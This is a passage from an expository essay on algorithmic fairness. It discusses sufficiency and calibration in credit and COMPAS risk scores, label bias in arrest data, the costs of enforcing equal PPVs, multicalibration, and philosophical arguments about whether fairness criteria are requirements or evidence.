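This bias is in the opposite direction to the one Castro describes. Suppose that, among people with a given score, police arrest 21% of each race for a violent crime. At the overall rates in the table, about 38% of the white people and 50% of the black people with that score would have offended. A score calibrated to these arrests would therefore understate violent offending by black people relative to white people.

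Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were black, police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each city, the rates for the two races were similar. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, and that people in heavily policed black communities may be less willing to cooperate with police. If either explanation is right, the lower arrest rate for black offenders could result from unfair treatment.

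These figures cover only crimes known to the police, who hear about roughly two in five violent victimisations, and they can't be used to identify repeat offenders. Even so, they show that choosing a more serious offence doesn't guarantee an unbiased label, and that the direction of any bias needs to be checked.

### Evidence that could settle a case

To settle whether a score treats groups alike, an auditor would need the true rate of the outcome at each score in each group, from a source that doesn't share the record's faults. In medicine, blood tests on a random sample of patients would come close to such a source, because they don't depend on who sees a doctor or how much the doctor spends. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that true outcomes for a few people can show which features a model should use, even if there are too few to train it.

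Evidence on crime is harder to get, but it exists for some offences. Researchers have compared speeding tickets with the movement of mobile phones, and drug arrests in Seattle with surveys and direct observation of who delivered drugs. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys of crime victims and drug users to estimate the share of each group's offences that lead to arrest, for each type of crime, and divides arrests by that share to estimate offences. It found that risk tools can seem less biased when researchers compare people with similar arrest records, because those people may have committed very different numbers of crimes.

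Surveys describe groups, but an auditor needs the rate at each score, and the chance of arrest can differ within a group. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that the most frequent offenders are less likely to be caught for any one crime. Studies that ask people about their own offences follow individuals, but most cover young people in a few places.

Without such evidence, an auditor can at least work out how large a bias would change the conclusion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis, and *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a version that bounds fairness measures for an assumed amount of error.

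Police rearrested nearly equal shares of the white and black defendants whom COMPAS labelled high risk (73% and 75%). But the shares who reoffended could differ more if police were more likely to catch reoffenders of one race. If police were 1.2 times as likely to catch a black reoffender as a white one, the reoffending rate among defendants with that label would be about 17% higher for white defendants than for black defendants. If police were instead 1.2 times as likely to catch a white reoffender, the rate would be about 23% higher for black defendants.

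## What happens when decisions are made to satisfy sufficiency

A regulator could require that a given score correspond to the same repayment rate in every group, or that borrowers in every group repay at the same overall rate. A lender that uses a calibrated score and a single threshold usually meets only the first requirement. To meet the second, it has to change who gets a loan.

### Turning away the best applicants

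Suppose a bank earns 7 units when a borrower repays and loses 3 when a borrower defaults, so a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above 30%. A loan counts as a positive prediction, so the PPV is the share of borrowers who repay. One group has 600 applicants, half with an 80% chance of repaying and half with a 40% chance. The other has 60, half with a 90% chance and half with a 50% chance. All 660 are worth lending to, but if the bank lends to everyone, the PPV is 60% in the large group and 70% in the small one.

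If the law requires equal PPVs, the bank can raise the large group's PPV to 70% by refusing 200 of the applicants with a 40% chance. Or it can lower the small group's PPV to 60% by refusing 20 of the 30 applicants with a 90% chance. Refusing weaker applicants from that group would raise its PPV instead.

| | Loans to large group | Loans to small group | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 600 (60% repay) | 60 (70% repay) | 2,040 |
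| Raise the large group's PPV | 400 (70% repay) | 60 (70% repay) | 1,840 |
| Lower the small group's PPV | 600 (60% repay) | 40 (60% repay) | 1,920 |

Lowering the small group's PPV to match the other group's costs the bank least. The bank therefore rejects 20 of its safest applicants in the small group while lending to everyone in that group with a 50% chance of repaying.

Baumann and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the common PPV is below a group's base rate. At a given PPV, the average profit per loan is fixed, so the bank wants to make as many loans as it can without changing the PPV. If the common PPV is above the group's base rate, the bank starts with the best applicants and works down until the group's PPV falls to the common level. This gives an ordinary threshold, though it can differ between groups. If the common PPV is below the base rate, the bank starts with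 the worst applicants and works up until the group's PPV rises to the common level, then refuses everyone above that threshold.

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found the same problem and gave a condition that rules it out. Ordinary thresholds remain best if the decisions the bank would make without a legal requirement for equal PPVs give every group a PPV at least as high as the highest base rate. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the lowest PPV is 60% and the highest base rate is 70%. A very strict lender, or an employer with few jobs to fill, will usually meet it. The danger is greatest for a small, highly qualified group. Zeng and colleagues recommend using a different fairness measure if the condition fails.

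Under some other fairness constraints, the best policy is still to detain the riskiest people in each group first. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows this for a court that must detain the same share of each group or have the same false positive rate in each.

A regulator could forbid upper limits by requiring the bank to prefer stronger applicants within each group. But the small group's PPV could not then fall below 70%, so the bank would refuse 200 people in the large group instead. Either way, some applicants lose loans that were worth making, and nobody gains one. Requiring calibrated scores would not deny any of them a loan, because a score equal to each applicant's chance of repaying is already calibrated.

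### Simulated borrowers and real defendants

Baumann and colleagues simulated three populations of borrowers, using the same payoffs of 7 and −3. In the third population, the second group is a tenth the size of the first group. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the first group.

| | Similar groups | Different base rates | Different base rates and sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 58% / 60% | 39% / 60% | 39% / 60% |
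| PPVs with a single 30% threshold | 65% / 63% | 51% / 63% | 51% / 63% |
| First group: who gets a loan | 27% or above | 44% or above | 37% or above |
| Second group: who gets a loan | 33% or above | 8% or above | 84% or below |
| Common PPV | 64% | 60% | 56% |

In the middle column, the group with the lower base rate faces the higher standard. The bank refuses applicants from that group who have a 40% chance of repaying, although it would profit from lending to them, and lends at an expected loss to applicants from the other group who have a 10% chance. When the other group is small, it is cheaper for the bank to refuse that group's best applicants instead.

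They then fitted a model to ProPublica's data on COMPAS defendants and calculated the best detention thresholds under three assumptions about the costs. In each pair, the first figure is for white defendants and the second is for all others.

| Worse mistake | Single threshold | PPVs with it | Thresholds for equal PPVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 65% / 68% | 52% / 49% |
| Needless detention, by ten times | 85% | 92% / 92% | 84% / 85% |
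| Releasing a reoffender, by ten times | 15% | 42% / 50% | 27% / 5% |

In the last row, a court that equalised PPVs would release a white defendant with a 25% risk and detain a black defendant with a 6% risk. With a single threshold of 15%, it would detain the first and release the second. Equalising only the false omission rates can be just as drastic. When needless detention is the worse mistake, the court would detain white defendants only at a risk of 98% or more, and everyone else at 62% or more.

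The middle row shows that a single threshold can produce nearly equal PPVs without any adjustment. But this depends on the costs, so PPVs that are equal at one court's threshold may be unequal at another's, even if both courts use the same model.

### Why full sufficiency usually needs a lottery

Full sufficiency requires equal false omission rates as well. Take two groups of 160 loan applicants, each with a base rate of 50%. In group A, 80 people have an 80% chance of repaying and 80 have a 20% chance. In group B, 80 have a 90% chance and 80 have a 10% chance. If the bank lends to the half of each group more likely to repay, the PPVs are 80% and 90%, and the false omission rates are 20% and 10%.

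The bank can't improve either rate in group A, so it has to make worse decisions in group B, for example by refusing 10 of the strong applicants and accepting 10 of the weak ones. Of the 80 people it accepts in group B, 63 + 1 = 64 repay, or 80%. Of the 80 it refuses, 9 + 7 = 16 would have repaid, or 20%. The decisions now satisfy sufficiency, but they are right only 80% of the time in group B, down from 90%, and nobody in group A is better off.

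The general reason is that the common PPV and false omission rate together determine the share of each group that the bank must accept. A threshold gives the bank only one number to adjust, so it usually can't achieve both the required share and the required PPV. Baumann and colleagues proved that, apart from coincidences, the best decisions under sufficiency reject some people in every group but one while accepting less qualified members of the same group.

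Their analysis assumes that scores vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett solve the problem exactly for scores with a limited number of values, such as COMPAS deciles. They assume the scores are calibrated within groups, and they let the decision-maker use lotteries.

The method represents each possible way of making decisions for a group as a point on a graph, with the PPV on the horizontal axis and the false omission rate on the vertical axis. If the bank ignores the scores, both rates equal the base rate, so group B's point is (0.5, 0.5). If it accepts the highest-scoring half of group B, the point is (0.9, 0.1). No other way of accepting half the group gives a point further from (0.5, 0.5).

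The bank can reach any point on the line between those two by using the threshold for some people and flipping a coin for the rest. In the example, it uses the threshold for a randomly chosen 75% of group B and a coin for the other 25%. Among those decided by coin, the bank rejects 10 of the 20 strong applicants and approves 10 of the 20 weak ones. The result for group B is (0.8, 0.2), three-quarters of the way from the coin's point to the threshold's.

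Each acceptance rate has its own line from (0.5, 0.5) to the threshold decision for that rate. (If people are tied at the threshold, a lottery decides which of them to accept.) The ends of these lines trace the edge of the region that the bank can reach for the group.

Sufficiency requires the bank to use the same point for both groups, so it has to choose from the overlap of their regions. For any overall acceptance rate, a higher PPV means a lower expected loss, so the best point lies on the edge of the overlap. That edge is usually the edge of one group's region but lies inside the other's, so the bank applies a threshold to the first group and randomizes some decisions for the second. The edge consists of a limited number of simple curves, and Benger and Ligett's algorithm searches them by solving a quadratic equation for the best point on each.

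The inputs are the possible scores, the share of each group with each score, the size of each group and the costs of the two kinds of mistake. The bank must also know each applicant's group, but it doesn't need their other features, new outcome data or a retrained model. If calibration is slightly off, with every score within two percentage points of the true rate, the groups' PPVs will differ by at most four points.

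Sometimes the regions don't overlap, and this becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. Decisions can then satisfy sufficiency only if everyone in at least one group gets the same decision. With two groups, accepting everyone in one and refusing everyone in the other always satisfies sufficiency trivially.

### Who bears the cost

Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on American FICO credit scores and COMPAS, comparing black and white people. They also tested it on Californian census records, predicting whether men and women earned more than $50,000. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

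| | Without a fairness constraint | Most accurate under sufficiency | Closest to separation under sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 88.2% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS | 66.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Census income | 81.9% | 81.7% | – |

These losses are small on average, but they fall unevenly. With the FICO scores, the unconstrained PPV was 91% for white applicants and 79% for black applicants. The most accurate decisions under sufficiency have a PPV of 91% for both. The algorithm still uses a threshold for black applicants, and raising a group's PPV with a threshold requires a higher threshold. A lender would therefore refuse some black applicants whom it would otherwise accept. The share of refused black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23%.

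The COMPAS result also puts a burden on black defendants. Under sufficiency, the most accurate policy flags every black defendant with a score of 5 or more. Without the constraint, a court aiming for accuracy would not flag those who score 5, since fewer than half of the people with that score reoffend. (Benger and Ligett gave both races the same reoffending rate at each score, which is only approximately true.)

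In the last column, the algorithm looks for the decisions that satisfy sufficiency and come closest to separation. It measures the distance from separation by how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates, averaged over everyone. Benger and Ligett stress that this version loses little accuracy. But their formula and published figures imply that it also reduces the distance only slightly, from about 0.150 to 0.146 for COMPAS and from 0.071 to 0.070 for FICO.

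### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Another policy is to keep the scores calibrated but require the decisions to have equal error rates. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, and *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows when it is possible.

They first found that a flag can come from a calibrated score with a given threshold exactly when, in every group, its PPV is at least as high as the threshold and its false omission rate is below it. One can build a score for such a flag by giving flagged people their group's PPV and everyone else their group's false omission rate.

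The available data must then allow a pair of error rates that meets the condition in both groups. The PPV requirement is harder to meet in the group with the lower base rate, and the false omission requirement is harder to meet in the group with the higher base rate. More informative features help because they allow lower error rates.

For COMPAS, Reich and Vijaykumar defined the outcome as staying free of arrest for two years and set the threshold at 54%, based on ProPublica's dividing line between low and higher scores. With Broward County's base rates, the condition requires a tool that can clear more than about 61% of the people who would stay free of arrest while clearing about 50% of those who would not. COMPAS can do this for both black and white defendants. The adjusted scores were calibrated for both groups, and decisions based on them had equal error rates across the two groups.

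Reich and Vijaykumar's method first chooses the error rates and then moves some people at random to different scores, changing the scores as little as possible overall. The decisions still violate predictive parity, as they must when base rates differ. Equalising error rates can also deprive individuals of a benefit. In a test on loans, the lender initially accepted 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less. After the rates were equalised, it accepted 73% of both groups, so it rejected some creditworthy applicants with more education whom it would previously have accepted.

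Pleiss and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they placed both requirements on the score itself. They asked for a score that was calibrated within groups and equalized just one kind of error between them, such as the average score among people without the outcome. Where this is possible, the best method is to make the score less informative for the group it predicts better, by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with that group's base rate.

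For COMPAS, even randomly withholding information could not equalize the average scores of black and white defendants who were not rearrested. The least informative calibrated score gives every white defendant the white base rate, about 39%, so the average for white defendants who are not rearrested can't exceed that. The average for black defendants who were not rearrested was already higher. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded with COMPAS because they equalized error rates at a threshold, which depend only on whether each person's score falls above or below it. Both methods rely on chance, and Pleiss and colleagues doubted that people would accept random withholding of information in courts or hospitals.

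Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, train models to balance departures from sufficiency and separation, with similar accuracy. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, instead let the decision-maker postpone some cases. If a court postpones enough cases that the remaining black and white defendants have the same distribution of calibrated scores, the two groups also have the same base rate. Any single threshold then gives them equal PPVs, false omission rates and error rates.

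Canetti and colleagues set aside COMPAS cases in three ways: only white defendants, only black defendants, or an equal share of each. They chose the cases to make the two groups' distributions match, so these aren't necessarily the difficult ones. Somebody still has to decide them, perhaps after a costlier investigation. Unless those later decisions are perfect, the four rates can't all be equal across the two groups once every decision is counted.

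## Whether fairness really requires sufficiency

Making decisions satisfy sufficiency can mean denying loans to good applicants. That might be justified if violating sufficiency were unfair in itself. Hedden's coin case shows that a fair yes-or-no prediction can violate sufficiency, but he left open whether a fair score can. Other philosophers have since argued against both the requirement and the usual reason for it, and one has proposed treating violations as evidence of unfairness rather than as unfair in themselves.

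### One person, many groups

The usual reason for thinking that fairness requires sufficiency is that a sufficient score means the same thing in every group. Many works give this reason, including Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that sufficiency doesn't guarantee this, because everybody belongs to many groups. Her argument also applies to calibration within groups.

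In her main example, eight groups of equal size all have a score of 8. The table gives the share of people in each group who have the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the outcome rate is 80% for both races, both ages and every combination of race and age, but it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white 20-year-old woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we consider only her race or only her age, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we consider all three. Each figure is correct for its group, and calibration by race does not determine which one we should apply to Emily.

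Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach later named it. One common answer is to use the narrowest group that has reliable statistics, which here gives 70%. But narrower groups have fewer members, and the narrowest of all contains only Emily, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Hu cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who doubts that any such rule will work in general.

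According to Hu, anyone who says that calibration by race makes Emily's 8 mean the same as the 8 of Jamal, a black man of 35, is assuming that race is the right reference class for both of them. If it were, nothing else about either person could change a reasonable estimate of their risk, which is implausible for any real tool. With COMPAS, for example, learning that a defendant is a woman should lower the estimate.

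A general method for choosing the right class would not rescue the argument. A judge who had one could look up the outcome rate in each defendant's class and would not need the reassurance that calibration is supposed to give. Hu thinks philosophers missed the problem because the people in their examples have so few features. The only feature of Hedden's people is their room, and the only feature of Long's students is their section.

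A score could avoid the problem by being calibrated for every group at once, but Hu says only a perfect predictor could do that. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves the corresponding result for sufficiency. A score satisfies sufficiency for every possible grouping only if nobody who has the outcome shares a score with anybody who doesn't. If two such people did share a score, dividing everyone with that score by outcome would produce one group with an outcome rate of 100% and another with a rate of 0%. Tolerating small differences between groups doesn't help, because this difference is the largest possible.

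These results matter less than they seem to, because nobody can pick out such groups until the outcomes are known. A score that equals the outcome rate among people with the same recorded features is calibrated for every group that those features define, even though it is far from perfect. Hu's argument still holds, because real scores fall short of that standard and the records will always lack some facts relevant to a person's risk.

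### What survives of the argument from meaning

Hu considers two replies. One is that calibration concerns groups, so it shows only that women who score 8 have the same average risk as men who score 8. She accepts this but finds it "cold comfort" for the people scored. Emily has one score and no separate score as a woman.

Hedden gives the other reply, that fairness forbids treating individuals worse *in virtue of* their group membership and that miscalibration seems to do this. Hu answers that most models combine many features, so a comparison by race can't show that race is the reason a particular score is wrong. The reason might be the person's age, or a combination of age and race. Sometimes we do know the reason, as when a model fits a minority badly because its training data contains few examples from that group. But then we know it from how the developers built the model, and couldn't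 have learned it from the comparison of rates alone.

A defender of sufficiency could make a good argument without relying on what scores mean. If 45% of the women who score 7 reoffend and the court's threshold for detention is 50%, detaining all of them does more harm than good by the court's own standard. That follows from their average risk alone, whatever the right reference class is for each woman. The court's mistakes then fall on women, who have grounds to object.

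So Hu's argument weakens a passed test as evidence of fairness more than it weakens a failed test as evidence of unfairness. She accepts that if outcome rates differ between groups at the same score, some people with that score must differ in risk. She also leaves open whether calibration has some other connection to fairness, for example as a diagnostic tool.

### Intersecting groups

An earlier example showed that checking a score for race and for sex in turn isn't enough, because it can still fail for the two combined. Stewart gives a starker example with seven people. The table multiplies the numbers by 100 and covers everyone with a score of 2/3. (The remaining 100 are white men who score 0 and don't have the outcome.)

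| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 200 have the outcome | 100 of 100 have the outcome |
| Women | 100 of 100 have the outcome | 100 of 200 have the outcome |

The outcome occurs in 200 of the 300 black people and 200 of the 300 white people, and the figures for men and women are the same. The score is therefore calibrated by race and by sex. But it is far too low for black women, all of whom have the outcome, and too high for black men, only half of whom do. If the outcome is success in a job, an employer who relies on the score will underrate every black woman.

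Stewart connects this to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used in 1989 to introduce the idea of intersectionality. General Motors hired no black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers by seniority, every black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five black women sued, but the court would not let them sue on behalf of black women in particular. It saw no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964.

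Checking the combined groups avoids this problem. If black women, black men, white women and white men with the same score all have the same outcome rate, any average of those rates is also the same. So, as Stewart proves, sufficiency for the combined groups guarantees sufficiency for race and for sex.

He also warns that an imperfect score sometimes can't be calibrated for even two groupings. His example has three people: a black man and a black woman who have the outcome, and a white man who doesn't. Calibration by sex requires the woman to score 1, because she is the only woman and has the outcome. If the score is imperfect, the two men must share a score of 1/2. But the black man is then the only black person with that score, and he has the outcome, so the score isn't calibrated by race.

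This result depends on everyone in each combined group having the same outcome, which will hardly ever happen in larger populations. When outcomes within a group differ, giving every member the group's outcome rate produces an imperfect score that is calibrated for race, for sex and for the combination. The practical difficulty is estimating those rates in advance.

### Multicalibration

In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a technical remedy called multicalibration. The developer lists many groups, which may overlap, and requires the score to be approximately calibrated in all of them. The method looks for a group and a score at which the outcome rate is too far from the score, changes those people's scores to that rate, and repeats until it finds no more errors of that size.

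In the earlier example, 400 people with the same score were divided equally by race and sex. The outcome rate was 70% for black women and white men, and 50% for black men and white women. If everyone's score was 0.6, the method might first find the black women and raise their scores to 0.7, then do the same for the white men, and then lower the other two groups to 0.5. The final scores are calibrated for all four combinations of race and sex.

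Each correction also makes the score more accurate. Moving the scores of a share *s* of the population by a distance *d* to that group's true outcome rate lowers the average squared loss by *sd*². Here each of the four corrections lowers it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so the loss falls from 0.24 to 0.23. The process has to stop because the loss can't fall below zero. If every correction moves the scores of at least 1% of people by at least 0.1, there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

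The method helps only groups on the list, and long lists need a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations. A sample of 10,000 people would have about ten people in each combination, and fewer once the developer divides them by score, so most of the apparent errors would be noise. In the worked example, the method also requires data on everyone's race and sex, and some people think a fair score must ignore both. Hansen and colleagues found that ordinary training often does about as well on tabular data.

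Hu argues that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. It makes individual predictions more likely to be right, but an imperfect score will still be wrong for some groups other than those for which it was calibrated.

She mentions one paper, by Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein (2023), that applies related methods to the problem itself. They start with two models that disagree. If one gives a large set of people a risk of 70% and the other gives them 50%, at least one must be wrong about that set's outcome rate by ten percentage points or more. The developer can use data on the set to find an error this large and correct it. Repeating this makes the two models agree about most people. It does not prove that the number they agree on is anyone's true risk, because a newly recorded feature could change both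 estimates.

### The committee that an audit would clear

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different argument against the requirement, comparing courts with employers. He calls sufficiency "calibration". In his example, a hiring committee judges whether applicants are qualified. Past discrimination has kept women from getting experience, so fewer of them are qualified. The committee judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their gender.

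| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Actually qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

Social scientists test for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass such an audit, because changing the name would never change its verdict. Yet its verdicts badly violate sufficiency. An outcome test would suggest prejudice against men, since the men it passes are qualified much more often than the women it passes.

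Lippert-Rasmussen builds a trilemma from the case, a set of three claims that each look plausible but can't all be true:

1. A lack of sufficiency is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. A lack of sufficiency is unfair bias in sentencing.

Giving up the first claim has odd results. Suppose the committee gave every man five extra points. If the men who passed were still more likely to be qualified than the women who passed, men could still complain of bias against them. It is also hard to say which men have a serious complaint about the original procedure, since only 18 of the 306 men the committee judged unqualified were in fact qualified.

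Giving up the second claim requires a relevant difference between the two settings, and he rejects four candidates. The use of an algorithm can't be the relevant difference, because a computer that reached the same verdicts as the committee would be no less fair. The difference between harm and benefit can't be either, since a job may turn out to be bad for the person who gets it, and avoiding prison is a benefit. He also doubts that it matters whether people volunteer the evidence about themselves or whether the decision-maker is the state. He admits that this doesn't prove the second claim, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who deny it.

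That leaves the third claim, which Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to revise. Long had argued that unequal false positive rates give a defendant no reason to wish to belong to another group, because the tool would have treated the same person in the same way. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in the hiring example likewise has a 10% chance of passing and would have had the same chance as a woman. If Long's argument refutes the complaint about false positives, it seems to refute this complaint about sufficiency too. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore suggests that a lack of sufficiency is unfair in sentencing *unless it reflects different base rates*. He is confident that we should judge the two settings alike but less sure about this way of doing it.

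The hiring case is less damaging to sufficiency than it first appears. "Qualified" is a yes-or-no verdict, and Hedden had already shown that fair verdicts can violate sufficiency. Also, an audit study tests only whether gender changes the verdict. The committee passes because it ignores gender, but since gender carries information, ignoring it violates sufficiency. Hedden's unlabelled coins involve the same conflict between ignoring a group and being calibrated for it. He was inclined to give up ignoring the group, whereas few people would want the committee to mark women down for being women. This suggests that sufficiency can be outweighed, though it could still be one part of fairness.

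The proposed revision also seems to excuse too much. COMPAS overstates the risk of women because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Since this violation reflects different base rates, the revised claim implies that it isn't unfair to women. Many people would disagree, presumably including a woman whom a court detained because her score ignored her gender. She has reason to want a different score, but no reason to wish she were a man, since a man with her record would have had the same score. Long's test of preferring another group therefore doesn't detect her complaint.

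### Base rate tracking

In 2022, the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a rival criterion called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024) explains in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the criterion is based on the idea that an algorithm may treat people differently only when relevant differences between them justify it.

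Hu reprints the example that Eva used to argue that a fair score can violate sufficiency. In it, an insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are equal in size.

| | Score | Actual accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

At a score of 5%, young drivers have more accidents than old drivers, and at a score of 10% they have fewer, so the score violates sufficiency for age. But both groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average accident rate of 3.75%, so base rate tracking holds. Eva considers the score fair to both groups because the errors offset each other.

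Hu doubts that many people will agree. An old driver with good credit pays as much as a young driver who is 50% more likely to have an accident. Old drivers with bad credit pay less than their risk warrants, but that is little consolation to those with good credit. Credit also doesn't predict accidents among the young drivers, yet the insurer gives half of them double the score of the other half. This is a persuasive objection to judging fairness between groups by averages alone.

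Sufficiency can also hold when base rate tracking fails. Suppose that in both groups, 50% of people who score 0.9 and 10% of people who score 0.1 have the outcome, so sufficiency holds. If half of the first group scores 0.9 and everyone else in both groups scores 0.1, the groups' average scores are 0.5 and 0.1, while their base rates are 30% and 10%. The difference in average scores is twice the difference in base rates, so base rate tracking fails.

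Relabelling the 0.9 as 0.5 would fix this. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that calibration within groups implies base rate tracking, because a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate. The redlining bank therefore satisfies base rate tracking as well. Its average scores are 18% for black applicants and 12% for white applicants, the same as their default rates.

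They also show that the new criterion doesn't escape the old conflict. As in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose that both are the same in every group. In a group with base rate p, the average score exceeds the base rate by

(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(x + 1 − y)

Base rate tracking requires this amount to be the same in every group. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when x + 1 − y = 0, which means that x = 0, y = 1 and the score is perfect. Using ratios instead of differences gives the same result. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) have since found a weaker consequence of calibration, called Spanning, that avoids this conflict.

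### When fairness means ignoring a difference

Under base rate tracking, a score must neither understate nor exaggerate a real difference between groups. Eva separates these two demands and thinks both are usually well founded. He says that if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be clearly unfair to predict similar rates for both.

But fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring a real difference. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes. Missing a house could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. No homeowner has a reasonable complaint, even though the scores violate both base rate tracking and sufficiency. They violate base rate tracking because the two groups have equal average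 scores despite different base rates, and sufficiency because a house scored 10 is more likely to have lead if its owner is Black.

Fleisher's second case is a college that scores applicants on their chance of graduating and raises the scores of black applicants to redress past injustice. A black applicant with a 7 is then less likely to graduate than a white applicant with a 7. Fleisher believes that affirmative action of this kind can be fair, though he recognises that others disagree.

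One could keep Eva's ban on exaggerating differences and drop his ban on understating them. The lead policy would then be acceptable, and so would a modest adjustment to admissions scores if black applicants had the lower graduation rate.

A defender of sufficiency could also reply that the city could keep accurate scores and treat every house, and that the college could keep accurate scores and set different thresholds. Both cases would then concern fair decisions rather than fair scores. This reply is convincing for the city, because its uniform 10 contains no information about any house and is really a decision. It is less convincing for the college. If everyone knows that the scores include an adjustment, it is hard to see how they would wrong anyone whom different thresholds would not.

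### Violations as evidence

Fleisher concludes from such cases that no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness or enough to guarantee it. He proposes that satisfying or violating one is evidence about fairness, just as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence about who committed the murder. Detectives look for fingerprints even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's knife can be stolen.

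To use a criterion as a reason for suspicion, an auditor first asks which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting, then works out what results a fair tool would produce. For example, a fair tool for helping people judge whether they could repay a loan should be equally informative for black and white users, so a violation of sufficiency is a reason to suspect that the tool is unfair. If the groups' repayment rates differ, a fair tool will also have unequal error rates, so unequal error rates are no reason for suspicion here.

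Loi and Heitz also held that the importance of sufficiency depends on how the score is used, but they treated it as a requirement in some settings. Fleisher objects that one can construct exceptions within almost any setting. Suppose a school gives money to pupils who might drop out, and equal false positive rates seem to be the right test. If the school favours black pupils to redress past wrongs, the rates will differ. He thinks the programme would still be fair, and that the unequal rates would still be worth investigating.

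Fleisher's treatment of COMPAS is more debatable. He accepts that its near-sufficiency is some evidence of fairness, but he thinks the unequal false positive rates outweigh it because they show that needless detention falls more heavily on black defendants. Yet any calibrated score of similar accuracy would have shown much the same inequality in Broward County, so the inequality is weak evidence that COMPAS is worse than another tool. It is better evidence of injustice in the society that produced the different rearrest rates, as he also says. He rejects a sharp division between a biased tool and an unjust system around it, but an auditor needs some such division because replacing the tool would not fix the system.

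The evidential view also explains why it can be pointless to force a score to pass a fairness test, a practice Fleisher calls "news management". A court could equalise false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but this would help no black defendant. The bank that turned away its safest applicants to equalise repayment rates did something similar.

### How far a sufficiency gap should move an auditor

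Evidence supports a suspicion to the extent that it is more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a score is unfair, meaning that it makes one group look riskier than good use of reliable information would. The table uses invented figures to show how the auditor's belief should change in three situations.

| | Chance of a large gap if the score is fair / unfair | Belief that it is unfair after a small gap | Belief that it is unfair after a large gap |
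|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases, reliable outcomes | 2% / 20% | 17% | 71% |
| Few cases, reliable outcomes | 30% / 40% | 18% | 25% |
| Many cases, arrests overstate one group's offending | 90% / 30% | 64% | 8% |

In the first situation, a small gap should barely change the auditor's view of whether the score is fair. Ordinary training tends to produce small gaps, and a redlining bank's score can have one too, so most unfair scores would also pass. A large gap should make the auditor much more suspicious, because a fair score would rarely have one. In the second situation, chance alone often produces a large gap, so even a failed test should barely change the auditor's view.

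In the third situation, police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. A score that tracks actual offending should then fail a sufficiency test based on arrests, as Castro's adjusted tool does, and a score that passes probably reflects the difference in policing. Failure is reassuring only if the more heavily policed group is arrested more often than the other group at the same score, since that is the gap the policing would produce.

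The auditor therefore needs to know how many cases each group has, how the outcomes were recorded, what the developer was trying to achieve and who chose the groups. A developer who tested fifty groupings and reported the three with the smallest gaps has given the auditor much less evidence than one who named the three in advance.

Once the auditor knows what caused a gap, knowing its size helps little in judging whether the score is unfair. Measuring the gender gap in COMPAS more precisely would show how much leaving out gender disadvantages women, but not whether a court should accept that disadvantage to give men and women with the same record the same score.
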